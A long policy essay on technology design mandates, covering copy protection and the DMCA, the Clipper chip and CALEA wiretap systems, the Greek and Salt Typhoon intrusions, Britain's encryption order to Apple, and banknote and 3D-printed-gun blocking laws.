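Copy protection is very different from an interlock in a car, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose a million people buy a protected film, and each has the same small, independent chance of releasing an unprotected copy.

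| Chance that a given buyer releases a copy | Average number of releases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 10% |

If circumvention became ten times rarer among car owners, it would cause nine-tenths less harm. Circumvention is also ten times rarer in the second row than in the first, but the film probably still leaks. The same would apply to an open-weight AI model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, if a user removed its safeguards and shared the result.

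The engineers recognised that the argument depends on how well copies spread. A file-sharing network needs ways to add, carry, find, store and play works, and an attack on any of these can hamper it. Napster, the first popular service, let users swap songs directly but kept a central index of who had what. The courts ordered it to police the index, and its users left as the choice of songs shrank. Gnutella had no central index, but a tiny fraction of its users supplied most of the files, and lawyers could identify those users. The engineers wrote that even weak protection would be highly effective if people shared only within small groups that never overlapped. They doubted this would happen, because friends, relatives and colleagues belong to several groups and would carry popular works between them.

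### Deterring the casual copier

A common reply is that copy protection can work without stopping experts, as long as it makes copying awkward enough that an ordinary customer buys the film instead of copying a friend's disc. Looking for a pirated version takes time, and the customer may end up with a poor copy, a virus or a lawyer's letter.

DVD sales partly support this reply. DVDs sold extremely well despite DeCSS, and Biddle and colleagues counted CSS as a great commercial success. But films were still large files in 2002, and the engineers thought that only determined or very price-sensitive people would download one when they could rent it for a few dollars. Some of the apparent effect of copy protection was therefore due to the inconvenience of downloading. Song files were too small for this inconvenience to protect them.

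"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" (2002) advised sellers to compete with piracy on convenience and low cost. It argued that a seller would probably earn more from unprotected files, because a protected song costs money and does less than the free version. Music's later history supports much of this. Apple's iTunes store dropped copy protection from its songs in 2009, and paid streaming later became the main way people pay for recorded music. For a monthly fee, subscribers can play almost any song immediately, which is easier than searching for a pirated file.

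Yet streaming services use encryption, despite the engineers' advice. It does not keep popular songs and films off the internet, where unprotected copies are still available. But it does stop an ordinary subscriber from paying for one month, saving thousands of songs and cancelling, which is the kind of casual copying the reply refers to. Both sides seem partly right, since protection could not prevent the first leak but helped make a convenient service profitable. It is hard to establish how much of the shift to paying came from convenience and how much from lawsuits against file-sharing services, but the shift happened without the broadcast flag or the Hollings bill.

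### What the ban on circumvention costs

The DMCA also affects people who have no interest in piracy. The Congressional Research Service gives two examples. Edward Felten, a professor who had defeated a system for protecting digital music, was threatened with legal action if he presented his findings. Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, faced criminal charges under the ban on tools. Neither case produced a definitive ruling on what the law allows. These are only two incidents, but court records would not show researchers who dropped a project for fear of a lawsuit.

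The DMCA has an exception for encryption research, but its conditions are awkward. Researchers must first make a good-faith effort to get permission, which may mean asking the company whose product they expect to find flaws in. A court also considers their training or employment, how they published their findings, and whether and when they reported them to the copyright owner. A separate exception for security testing requires permission from the computer's owner or operator.

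Manufacturers have also used the law to protect markets that have little to do with copyright. Most modern machines contain software, which copyright covers, so a lock on the software can also restrict repairs or spare parts. The printer company Lexmark sued Static Control, a firm in the refilled toner cartridge business, and lost. In 2005, Burk saw signs that judges were beginning to curb anticompetitive uses of the law. But a small competitor may not be able to afford a lawsuit, even one it would win. Pluralistic describes similar disputes over tractors and cars, whose makers have resisted attempts to let owners modify the software.

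Congress expected some problems of this kind and allowed for exemptions. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, decides which users the ban would unfairly hinder and exempts them for the next three years. The current exemptions run from October 2024 to October 2027. They cover repairs to cars, tractors and many consumer devices, as well as good-faith security research. The 2024 round added repairs to commercial kitchen equipment, after complaints about ice-cream machines that only authorised technicians could fix.

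These exemptions cover bypassing an access control, but the Librarian cannot exempt the sale of tools for doing so. A farmer can therefore lawfully break the lock on a tractor's software to repair the tractor, but few farmers can write a program that does this, and a company that sells them one may be breaking the law.

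## Backdoors and wiretap access

A backdoor is a means of access to protected data or systems, built in for someone other than the user. Owners have a reason to remove copy protection, but few would notice a backdoor. The main danger is that an outsider will find and use it.

In 1993 the US government promoted Clipper, an encryption chip for which it would hold spare keys, but hardly anyone bought it. A year later Congress passed CALEA, a telephone wiretap law that is still in force. Intruders have since broken into networks equipped for lawful wiretaps, first in Greece and then in the United States. The dispute over government access has moved to stored data, because the British government has ordered Apple to remain able to help investigators.

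### How Clipper worked

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Clipper used a cipher called Skipjack, which the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, had designed in secret. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how the system gave the government access without breaking the cipher.

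Two Clipper telephones agreed on a new 80-bit session key for each call. Before either chip would decrypt anything, it had to receive a Law Enforcement Access Field, a 128-bit block with three parts, from the other chip.

| Part of the field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip number | 32 bits | To identify the chip that made the field |
| Session key, encrypted with that chip's own key | 80 bits | To let the government recover the key to the call |
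| Checksum | 16 bits | To let the receiving chip detect a false or altered field |

A checksum is a short number, calculated from other data, that usually stops matching if the data changes. The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared.

Police with a court order would have listened to a call in four steps:

1. Record the encrypted call and its access field.
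2. Decrypt the field with the family key, which reveals the chip number.
3. Send the number to two escrow agencies, each of which returns its share of that chip's key.
4. Combine the shares to get the chip's key, use it to decrypt the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the call.

Each share was as long as the key itself, rather than half of it. A bit of the key was 1 where the shares differed and 0 where they matched, so if a key began 1011 and one share began 0110, the other share had to begin 1101. A thief or a corrupt official would have needed both agencies' records, because with only one share every possible key would still be equally likely.

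### Voluntary, with pressure

The government promoted Clipper through its export rules and its own purchases. No law required anyone to use it, and Americans could still use any other encryption within the United States, so it was not strictly a design mandate.

American law classed encryption products as munitions, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad. The government made clear that it would not license encryption it could not break. Clipper was the one form of strong encryption that companies could export freely, so a manufacturer that wanted to sell the same secure product at home and abroad had little choice but to use it.

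In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fit between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with the ordinary cipher of the time. The government worried that criminals would use it, so it persuaded AT&T to switch to Clipper and in return agreed to buy a large number of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the old ones.

### A false field that passed the test

Matt Blaze was then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. The NSA gave him a sample Tessera card, which contained a close relative of the Clipper chip, and agreed that he could publish what he found. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) examined how the chips made sure that users sent a genuine access field.

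The receiving chip had the family key and the session key, so it could decrypt the field and recalculate the checksum. The checksum was its only way to detect a fake field, because without the sending chip's own key it could not check whether the 80 bits in the middle contained the session key or whether the chip number was real.

A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit field has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, and finding one that passes takes about 65,000 attempts on average. This requires no secrets, because a chip will accept or reject each attempt. The field that passes contains a meaningless chip number and a meaningless key. A "rogue" device built this way could talk to any ordinary Clipper device with the full strength of Skipjack, and police who recorded the call could not decrypt it.

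At 25 attempts a second, the search would take about 44 minutes. Each extra bit in the checksum would have doubled that time, and a 32-bit checksum would have raised it to more than five years. But the chip number and the encrypted key already took up 112 of the field's 128 bits, so a longer checksum would have needed a longer field.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, answered that Clipper had met its basic design objective. NIST (1994) called it the only technology that offered users very secure communications while allowing lawful wiretaps, and stressed that its use was "strictly voluntary". An AT&T spokesman, quoted in an article archived by the EFF, Tien's organisation, said the finding did not apply to telephones. They generated the field during the call and gave the user no access to it, whereas Tessera was for email and stored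 files.

Clipper was aimed at people with something to hide from the police, and they would be the most willing to take a phone apart and then wait most of an hour for each call to connect. The spokesman was right about ordinary callers, who would not go to that trouble, and Blaze's method did not let anyone eavesdrop on an honest user. But two people who planned ahead had an easier option, which was to encrypt a message with ordinary software before passing it to the chip. Police who removed the government's layer of encryption would then find another underneath.

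### Why the market refused it

Blaze thinks that his paper may have hastened Clipper's end but that the scheme would have failed anyway, mainly because of its cost and the difficulty of protecting a growing database of keys. By the 1990s software could encrypt messages for almost nothing, while Clipper required buyers to pay for special hardware. They also had to trust a cipher, Skipjack, that outside experts could not inspect until the NSA published it in 1998. A foreign bank would have had even less reason to buy a telephone when the US government held copies of its keys.

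AT&T remained the only company to make a full product with the system, and Clipper never became common enough for anyone to find out whether police could use it. The V-chip also went largely unused, but Congress had required one in every new television. The government tried several revised schemes under the name "key recovery", then gave up at the end of the decade and relaxed the export rules that had been its main leverage. Encryption without spare keys spread through ordinary software soon afterwards.

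### CALEA: a wiretap in every network

CALEA deals with a different problem, the growing difficulty of wiretapping. Police had traditionally tapped a telephone by connecting to its wire, but digital exchanges, call forwarding and mobile phones made this harder. A court could order a company to help, but the company might have no way to do so.

The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) lists four capabilities that the law requires carriers to build in. A carrier must be able to intercept a particular subscriber's communications, identify who is calling whom, deliver the communications and the calling information to the government, and do this unobtrusively while protecting everyone else's privacy. Under section 105, a wiretap inside the carrier's exchanges requires a court order or other lawful authority, and one of the carrier's own employees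 must act to start it.

Today police usually submit a request through a secure website run by the carrier, according to Nextgov's *FCC votes to reverse telecom security rulemaking issued under Biden*. Once an employee approves it, investigators can receive records of the target's calls and location or, with a special order, listen live.

CALEA leaves the design to carriers and forbids the police to demand a particular one. A carrier complies if it follows a published industry standard, and it may build its own system or buy one. This helped the law outlast the technology of 1994. The Audio Home Recording Act defined its machines so narrowly that it missed computers, but CALEA also let the FCC extend the duty to any service that replaces a substantial part of local telephone service. In 2005 the FCC used this power to cover companies that provide broadband connections and internet telephone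 services that can call ordinary numbers.

The law still has large gaps. It does not cover online information services such as email, and a carrier has to decrypt its customers' communications only if it supplied the encryption and has the key. Police can therefore get a copy of everything that passes through a suspect's broadband connection but may be unable to read most of it.

There is little public evidence that CALEA has helped investigators, considering the law's age. Nextgov calls it a mainstay of law enforcement's surveillance toolkit, and the official report for 2010, which Blaze cites, counted 3,194 wiretaps. That shows police use wiretaps heavily, but not how many would have been impossible without the law, since carriers already had to help under court orders and might have built similar tools to make that cheaper. CALEA probably made wiretaps faster and more dependable, but a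 fair test of how much it helped would need to compare the number of orders carriers could not carry out before and after they complied with CALEA.

### Greece, 2004–05

Around the time of the Athens Olympics, somebody tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including those of the prime minister and senior ministers. The computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the operation in *The Athens Affair* (2007).

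Vodafone used Ericsson exchanges, whose software included a function for lawful wiretaps because operators in many countries needed one. Vodafone had not bought the separate program for ordering and tracking wiretaps. The intruders installed hidden software that sent commands directly to the wiretap function, which copied each target's calls to prepaid mobile phones where the intruders could listen or record. Without the management program, employees had no list of active wiretaps to compare with the court orders.

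The operation lasted for months and came to light by accident. In January 2005 the intruders updated their software, which stopped some customers' text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and Ericsson found the hidden program in March.

This is the clearest case of outsiders using a wiretap function for its intended purpose against the wrong people. Without that function, they would have had to write their own software to copy calls inside a very complicated exchange. They were perhaps skilled enough to do that, but the manufacturer had already written much of the code they needed.

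### Salt Typhoon

In September 2024 the press reported that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had broken into American telephone and internet companies. The FCC puts the number of companies at eight or more. Nextgov reports that by August 2025 the FBI had concluded that the campaign affected more than 80 countries.

News reports often describe this as a break-in through the wiretap systems that CALEA requires, but the official statements are more limited. The FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered police requests. Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that the FBI said much the same in April 2025.

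| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| The hackers stole call records in bulk | The FBI and CISA confirm the theft of call records |
| They copied information about court-ordered surveillance | The FBI and CISA confirm it for "certain information" |
| They used the wiretap systems to target politicians' calls | Nextgov reports it, but the official statement does not say how they got the communications |
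| They first entered the networks through the wiretap systems | The official accounts don't say this, and point to known security flaws in network equipment |

The confirmed part is serious because a foreign spy agency with a list of wiretap targets would know which of its agents the Americans had found. In Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), an official said that CALEA systems also handle some national security orders against suspected foreign agents, but would not say which intelligence systems the hackers had reached.

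But much of the damage didn't depend on CALEA. Carriers keep call records for billing and for running their networks, so hackers could have stolen them even without a wiretap law. In December 2024, officials said they thought the hackers had wanted broad access to Americans' information rather than surveillance orders in particular, according to Fortune (2024). Salt Typhoon is therefore good evidence that wiretap systems attract spies and that carriers guarded them badly, but weaker evidence than the Greek case that a wiretap function makes eavesdropping easier.

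### A security duty that lasted ten months

The FCC responded on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of president. It ruled, with immediate effect, that section 105 of CALEA obliges carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception. The FCC said carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic precautions, such as changing default passwords, requiring more than a password to log in and limiting access by role. It added that failing to fix known flaws would also appear to breach the duty. It argued that these precautions had to cover the whole company, because intruders can enter through an office computer and move from there to the exchange. It also proposed more detailed rules.

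On 20 November 2025, under a new chairman, the FCC voted 2–1 to cancel both the ruling and the proposal. It argued that section 105 covers only interceptions within a carrier's "switching premises", and that American wiretap law generally treats interception as capturing messages in transit, not stealing stored records. It also said it could not enforce its reading of the law without first making rules. On policy, it objected that the duty was vague and was the same for every carrier regardless of size or risk. It preferred to rely on carriers' voluntary promises to fix flaws faster, review who has access and share information about attacks.

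In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez (2025) dissented, arguing that section 105 does impose a duty to keep networks secure. She wrote that if the problem was vagueness or lack of public comment, the FCC could have asked for comments and improved the rules. She had proposed this, but the majority declined. Without standards, nobody would be able to tell after the next breach which safeguards a carrier should have had.

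The majority's argument about the wording of section 105 is reasonable, because the section reads more like a rule on who may start a wiretap than a general security code. Its claim that the ruling would not have worked is less convincing, because the FCC itself says the hackers used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, which the January ruling told carriers to fix. The carriers have voluntarily promised much the same fixes, but the FCC cannot penalise a carrier merely for breaking a voluntary promise. American law still requires carriers to have a wiretap function, but the FCC no longer reads CALEA as requiring them to secure the network around it.

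### Britain's orders to Apple

Apple encrypts the data customers store in iCloud. By default Apple holds the keys, so it can hand over backups and photos when it receives a warrant. If a customer turns on Advanced Data Protection, the keys for most data exist only on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read that data even if a court orders it to.

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, a secret order requiring it to be able to assist with surveillance. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice covering users anywhere in the world. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that court documents described the notice as requiring Apple to remove electronic protection where "reasonably practicable" and to provide access to iCloud data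 under a warrant, including data covered by Advanced Data Protection.

Later that month Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain and stressed that it had "never built a backdoor or master key", The Record reported. It did not announce a new way into the encrypted accounts. British customers who already used the setting would eventually have to turn it off to keep their accounts. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 new British users still could not switch it on, existing users had no deadline for switching it off, and it was still available elsewhere.

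The legal dispute has gone on for almost two years. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) give the main events:

- **Early 2025:** Apple challenged the notice before the tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance powers. In April the tribunal refused to keep the existence of the case secret.
- **August 2025:** Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data.
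- **October 2025:** The Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, aimed at British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's case soon afterwards because circumstances had changed.
- **July 2026:** Apple brought a second complaint.
- **19 November 2026:** The tribunal confirmed publicly that the government had given Apple a notice.

The UK government had argued that confirming the existence of its encryption order to Apple would damage national security. The judges disagreed, writing that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges found ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised newspaper briefings about the order. Its contents remain secret for now, and the tribunal has not decided whether the order is lawful. The parties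 expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

Apple's challenge has five grounds, two of which the tribunal can hear entirely in public: whether the power extends to interception outside Britain, and whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. If the government can, a company might be unable to sell a service in Britain that is secure against the company itself.

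Tien worried about invisible rules built into technology. The notice was secret by law, but Apple could not withdraw a security setting without its customers finding out. The public might never have learned of a notice that required a hidden change, or one that arrived before a company had launched the feature.

### The case for access

Most people accept that a judge can authorise the police to enter a suspect's home, open a parcel or search a car. The British government, quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), sees no reason to treat online data differently. It says its powers have strict safeguards and never give it direct access to a company's systems. If Apple can put data beyond the reach of any warrant, Apple has made a decision about public safety that the government thinks should belong to elected politicians and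 judges.

Technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not switch to a product without a backdoor, as critics usually predict, even once they knew about the access. Some evidence supports this. It is common knowledge that police can tap telephones, yet police still ran thousands of wiretaps in 2010. The V-chip studies also found that most people never changed a default setting, and many criminals are presumably no more diligent. Access can also be useful without catching everyone, because a criminal who avoids a wiretap does not make the others harder to tap. Copy protection is different, since one expert who releases an unprotected copy of a film makes it available to everyone.

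Blaze disputes how much the police need backdoors. In 2010, investigators encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 wiretaps, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. He argues that the readable text, or a key to it, is nearly always on a computer they can seize, hack or otherwise reach. Breaking into one suspect's device does not weaken anyone else's encryption.

Those figures are a poor guide to the present. They date from before end-to-end encryption, which only the people communicating can undo, became standard in popular messaging apps. They also leave out cases where the police never asked for a wiretap because they expected it to be useless. Hacking devices one by one is slow and expensive, and it depends on flaws that the manufacturer is trying to fix. A small police force investigating a kidnapping may not be able to do it in time.

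### The security objection

The strongest argument against a backdoor for the police, even if they never abuse it, is that its use cannot be limited to them. Blaze made this argument about Clipper's store of keys, which would have become a more attractive target with every chip sold. Liberty (2026), a British civil-liberties group, argues that a backdoor into iCloud would put at risk the health records, bank details and private photographs of people who are not suspected of anything. Location checks in AI chips have raised similar fears of a hidden backdoor.

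Good security at any one moment may not be enough, because the risk of a break-in adds up over years and across companies. Suppose, for illustration, that hackers have a 1% chance each year of breaking into a given access system. Over 30 years, roughly CALEA's age, the chance of at least one break-in is 26%. If nine companies each run such a system and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one will suffer a break-in over the same period is 93%. A mandate that covers many companies for decades therefore needs each of them to be secure nearly all the time.

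Supporters can rightly answer that the known failures were avoidable, since Vodafone lacked the program for keeping track of wiretaps and American carriers had left known flaws unfixed. A law could require better security along with access, but in practice governments have insisted far more on access than on security. CALEA had been in force for 30 years before the FCC read it as requiring basic precautions across a carrier's network, and the FCC abandoned that reading within a year.

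The risk also depends on what the company could do before the mandate. A telephone carrier can already copy the calls that pass through its exchange, so a wiretap function makes copying easier without removing any protection that callers had. Apple has no such access to data under Advanced Data Protection. To provide it, Apple has to hold keys that it would otherwise not have, and anyone who broke into Apple or bribed the right employee could then try to use them. Apple has to make every customer's data readable in this way, even if a warrant names only one suspect.

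For this reason, the case for access seems much stronger for telephone networks than for data that only the customer can read. Apple's response makes the British order somewhat less dangerous than a new secret backdoor would have been, since it gave new customers the default arrangement most iCloud users already had. But it left British journalists, lawyers and officials without a protection that people in other countries can still choose. A criminal can also avoid the order by keeping backups at home.

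Figures on how often Advanced Data Protection had stopped an investigation would help settle whether that loss is worth bearing. The government could hardly publish them while it refused to confirm that it had given Apple a notice, but it has not had that excuse since November.

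## Machines that must recognise a forbidden job: banknotes and printed guns

Some constraints work only if a machine can recognise what it is being used to make, whereas a telephone exchange can copy a suspect's calls without interpreting them. Many colour copiers and image programs block the reproduction of banknotes, and in 2026 New York and California passed laws meant to stop 3D printers from making guns. The banknote system has run for more than twenty years. The printer laws have not blocked anything yet, because both laws depend on experts first finding the technology feasible.

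### How a copier recognises a banknote

Central banks put a known mark in the design of their notes, and copiers search each scan for it, so they do not have to recognise money by its general appearance. One such mark, in use since about 1996, is a pattern of small rings. Central banks did not announce it, but Markus Kuhn, a computer security researcher, found it on the 10-euro note in 2002 while experimenting with a Xerox copier that would not copy banknotes.

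A later system, the Counterfeit Deterrence System, uses a digital watermark, a pattern hidden in the note's artwork that software can detect. Currency News describes the watermark, made by Digimarc, as the central part of the system, which was introduced in 2004. When someone tries to reproduce a protected note, the equipment stops the job and alerts the user.

The system belongs to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), whose members are 36 central banks and note printers. The central bank governors of the G10, a group of large economies, authorised its development in May 2000 because home computers and scanners were making counterfeiting easier. The system is not a design mandate, and the CBCDG says several leading hardware and software makers adopted it voluntarily.

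The CBCDG says that counterfeiting remains low overall, but it is unclear how much the system contributed, because central banks also improved the paper, inks and holograms of their notes over the same years. Professional counterfeiters with a printing press don't need an office copier, so the system probably stops mainly people who would otherwise have tried to copy notes with a scanner. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many such people there are.

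### Why banknotes are an easy case

There are few banknote designs, and each stays in use for years. Central banks control the designs and want machines to recognise them, so they can add a mark that machines can detect. An ordinary letter or holiday photograph does not contain the mark, so false alarms should be rare. Labels on AI output also depend on somebody being willing to add a mark.

Counterfeiters also have little freedom to change the design, because shopkeepers will refuse a note that doesn't look real. This may be the most important advantage, since a machine can recognise a forgery by the same features that make it useful.

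A fairly small number of companies make most copiers and image software, so a few agreements cover much of the market. These companies lose almost nothing by cooperating, because hardly anyone chooses a copier for its ability to copy money, though an artist or advertiser may occasionally have a good reason to reproduce a banknote. By contrast, the DVD region lock failed partly because buyers wanted players without it.

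### Three states and their printer laws

A 3D printer builds an object in layers, usually from melted plastic. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) gives a trade association's estimate that the number of printers worldwide grew from 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million. Some printers cost a few hundred dollars. American police recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, counting only those they reported to federal authorities. These guns usually have no serial number, which makes them hard to trace. Some were made from kits, and the federal report did not give the number made with 3D printers, so the rise is weak evidence of how many guns a printer law could prevent.

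Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026) proposed the strictest design mandate. It would have banned the sale, after 1 July 2027, of any 3D printer that could not reject gun parts "with a high degree of reliability". The block would have had to stop even users with significant technical skill from defeating it. A company that broke the law would have committed a felony and faced a fine of up to $15,000. The bill died in March 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

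Washington instead passed *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2320* (2026), which regulates making guns with printers and milling machines, and the digital files used to do so. It doesn't require printers to do anything. The governor signed it on 24 March, and The Front (2026), a student newspaper, reported that it would take effect on 1 July.

New York enacted the first blocking mandate on 27 May 2026, as part of its budget. Under New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C A. 10005--C* (2026), a printer must not begin any job until software has checked the file and found that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The definition of a printer includes machines that carve an object out of solid material. The law sets out four steps:

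1. By late August 2026, state agencies must convene a working group of experts.
2. Within a year, the group must recommend minimum standards, including safeguards against circumvention.
3. Within nine months of receiving them, the state must issue rules.
4. One year after that, it becomes illegal to sell or deliver a printer without the technology.

If everyone takes the full time allowed, the ban will begin in about May 2029. But if the group finds that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state need not write any rules until the group changes its mind. The law's fine of $5,000 per product applies only to members of the "gun industry", defined as businesses that deal in guns, ammunition, accessories, parts or gun files. An ordinary printer company may not be covered, though the attorney general could still ask a court to stop its sales.

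California's law was also weakened before it passed. Earlier versions, collected in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), would have banned the sale of printers without blocking software from December 2029 and made it a crime to disable the software to make guns. Legislators removed the criminal provision in July and the fixed dates in August. The governor signed the amended bill on 26 September.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), requires California's Department of Justice to check every three months, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM International, a private standards body, has published a standard for technology that blocks gun printing. If the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to issue its own requirements, and the sales ban starts a year later. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department may stop checking.

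| Bill or law | What printers must do | Status | When the sales ban starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington HB 2321 | Reject gun parts and resist a skilled user | Died in March 2026 | Would have been July 2027 |
| Washington HB 2320 | Nothing | In force | No ban |
| New York | Check every job against state standards | Signed in May 2026 | About May 2029, if the working group finds it feasible |
| California AB 2047 | Check every job against state standards | Signed in September 2026 | Mid-2030 if ASTM publishes by July 2027 and the state takes its full two years, but possibly never |

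California's condition gives the industry a good deal of influence. Unlike the V-chip law, California's law has no fallback if the industry produces nothing acceptable, so printer companies that dislike the mandate could try to delay a standard at ASTM. After July 2029, nobody would have to keep waiting for one.

Neither state requires owners to give up printers they already have. But California's ban covers any sale or "transfer for consideration", and its wording makes no exception for second-hand machines.

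### From a design file to a moving nozzle

To print an object, a user starts with a design file that describes its surface, often as a mesh of small triangles. A program called a slicer cuts the shape into thin layers and turns each layer into a list of movements for the printer's nozzle. The printer's firmware, the software built into the machine, then carries out those movements. The electronics company Adafruit has argued that the printer simply follows instructions, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*.

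Washington's failed bill named three places to put the check, and each has a drawback.

The *firmware* could check every list of movements it receives. This would catch jobs from any slicer, but the firmware would have to reconstruct the object from the movements, often on a cheap processor designed to run motors.

A *single slicer* could do the checking if the printer accepted jobs only from that program. The slicer can examine the whole shape, but the owner could not switch to a better program.

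The printer could also accept jobs from *several approved slicers*, each of which would have to prove its identity with a digital watermark or something similar. This gives owners more choice, but it resembles the DVD system, which failed once somebody extracted a secret from a licensed player.

All three designs depend on firmware that the owner cannot replace. Many hobby printers run open-source firmware, which anyone can read, alter and reinstall. A manufacturer could lock the firmware, but this would also prevent owners from repairing or improving their machines, as software locks have done with tractors. Neither New York's printer mandate nor California's final law makes it a crime to remove the block, although making an illegal gun is still a crime.

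### Recognising a part without a mark

People who publish gun designs don't want to help printers recognise them, so the software has to identify the designs without a deliberate mark. New York's law lets the state build a library of gun files and scans of seized weapons for developers to use. The software can easily detect an exact copy of a file in the library. But any small change to the file prevents an exact match, so the software also has to measure how similar two shapes are.

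A forged banknote has to look like a real one, but a gun part only has to work, so a designer can change much of its outside. Designers have less freedom with parts that must fit an existing weapon, such as devices that convert a pistol into a machine gun, so these may be a more realistic target for detection than guns in general. Designers can also divide a part into pieces that are less recognisable separately, and a printer that checks one job at a time may not detect that they belong together.

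The software can also mistake innocent objects for guns. *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) gives the example of a hand drill, which has a grip and a barrel-like body. Blocking the model would stop everyone from printing the drill, but allowing it would let a designer disguise a gun as one. Tubes, springs and brackets are even harder to classify, because the same shape may be used in a gun or a garden tool.

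Looser matching catches more altered gun parts but also stops more drills. This trade-off is worse because the forbidden act is rare, as it is with sensors for drunk drivers. If one job in 10,000 were a gun part, software that wrongly refused 1% of innocent jobs would stop about 100 of them for every gun part it caught.

Both sides have offered little data on feasibility. A representative of Physna, which develops shape-matching software, told ABC News that geometric search is "mature" and "ready to be applied to this problem", but the report gives no error rates. NRA-ILA's *California* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, cites 3D-printing professionals who say that the technology doesn't exist and cannot be built. Physna's claim is too strong without a test against people who are trying to hide a gun part, and the professionals' claim is too strong because software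 can certainly recognise an unaltered copy of a known file.

A useful test would run the software on known gun files, versions altered to evade detection, and many thousands of ordinary jobs, and report how many of each it stopped. New York's working group has to recommend minimum performance standards and will find it hard to do so sensibly without these figures.

### The case for stopping casual makers

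Supporters think the software can be useful even if it doesn't catch everyone, and Washington's bill stated this outright. Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, argues that rules for files and printers would add barriers for people who want illegal guns. *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the California bill, as saying that it "stops these weapons at the source". Police can often enforce laws on conduct only after they have found a gun, and a gun without a serial number is hard to trace to its maker.

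This argument has some force. Most parents never changed the V-chip's settings, and some people who download a gun file would presumably give up if the printer blocked it. Suppose half of all printers in use had the technology, 60% of would-be gun makers with such a printer tried an unaltered file on unaltered firmware, and the software caught 80% of those files. It would then stop 24% of all attempts. That could be worthwhile if false alarms were rare and the people it stopped did not try again.

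They might well try again, though. Printing a gun takes more effort than copying a banknote, since the maker has to find a design, print it well and assemble it, often with metal parts. People prepared to do this are probably more persistent than the average television owner. Once an expert has published an altered file that passes the check, or firmware that omits it, a beginner can also download it. Biddle and colleagues identified the same weakness in copy protection, although here each user still has to make the gun.

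People can also avoid the block by using old printers or printers from other states. New York cannot stop residents from buying a printer in Pennsylvania and driving it home, just as Cincinnati could not fit speed governors to visitors' cars in 1923. A mandate in two large states might persuade manufacturers to build the block into every printer they sell, but only if that is cheaper than making separate versions.

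### What lawful users stand to lose

ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026) reports that printer manufacturers helped craft New York's law. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, however, told ABC News that although the association supports the legislation in both states, "it's not going to work" because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. He called it mostly a political statement.

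David Tobin, who led much of the opposition in California, points out that these guns are already illegal and says the state should enforce existing law instead of restricting everyone who owns a printer. Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls* notes that some manufacturers must by law keep their printers offline because their designs are sensitive. These manufacturers could not use a system that sent each file to an outside server for checking.

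The EFF's objections are broader. Mir (2026), in *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder*, calls the mandate "surveillance and censorship" and fears for the work of artists, researchers and hobbyists. New York's law does not require printers to report anyone, but it does not forbid surveillance either. A manufacturer could comply by uploading every design to its own servers and keeping a copy. By contrast, the CBCDG says its banknote system does not track users. New York could reduce the risk by requiring printers to check files locally and discard the results, though the printers would still need regular updates to recognise new designs.

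The EFF also warns that established manufacturers could fill New York's working group and favour standards that shut out new competitors and tie customers to their own software. This worry seems reasonable because a single approved slicer is one of the simplest ways to comply. If the group found that the technology doesn't work, that would only pause the mandate, because a company with a new product could ask the group to look again.

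## Emissions controls and makers who cheat

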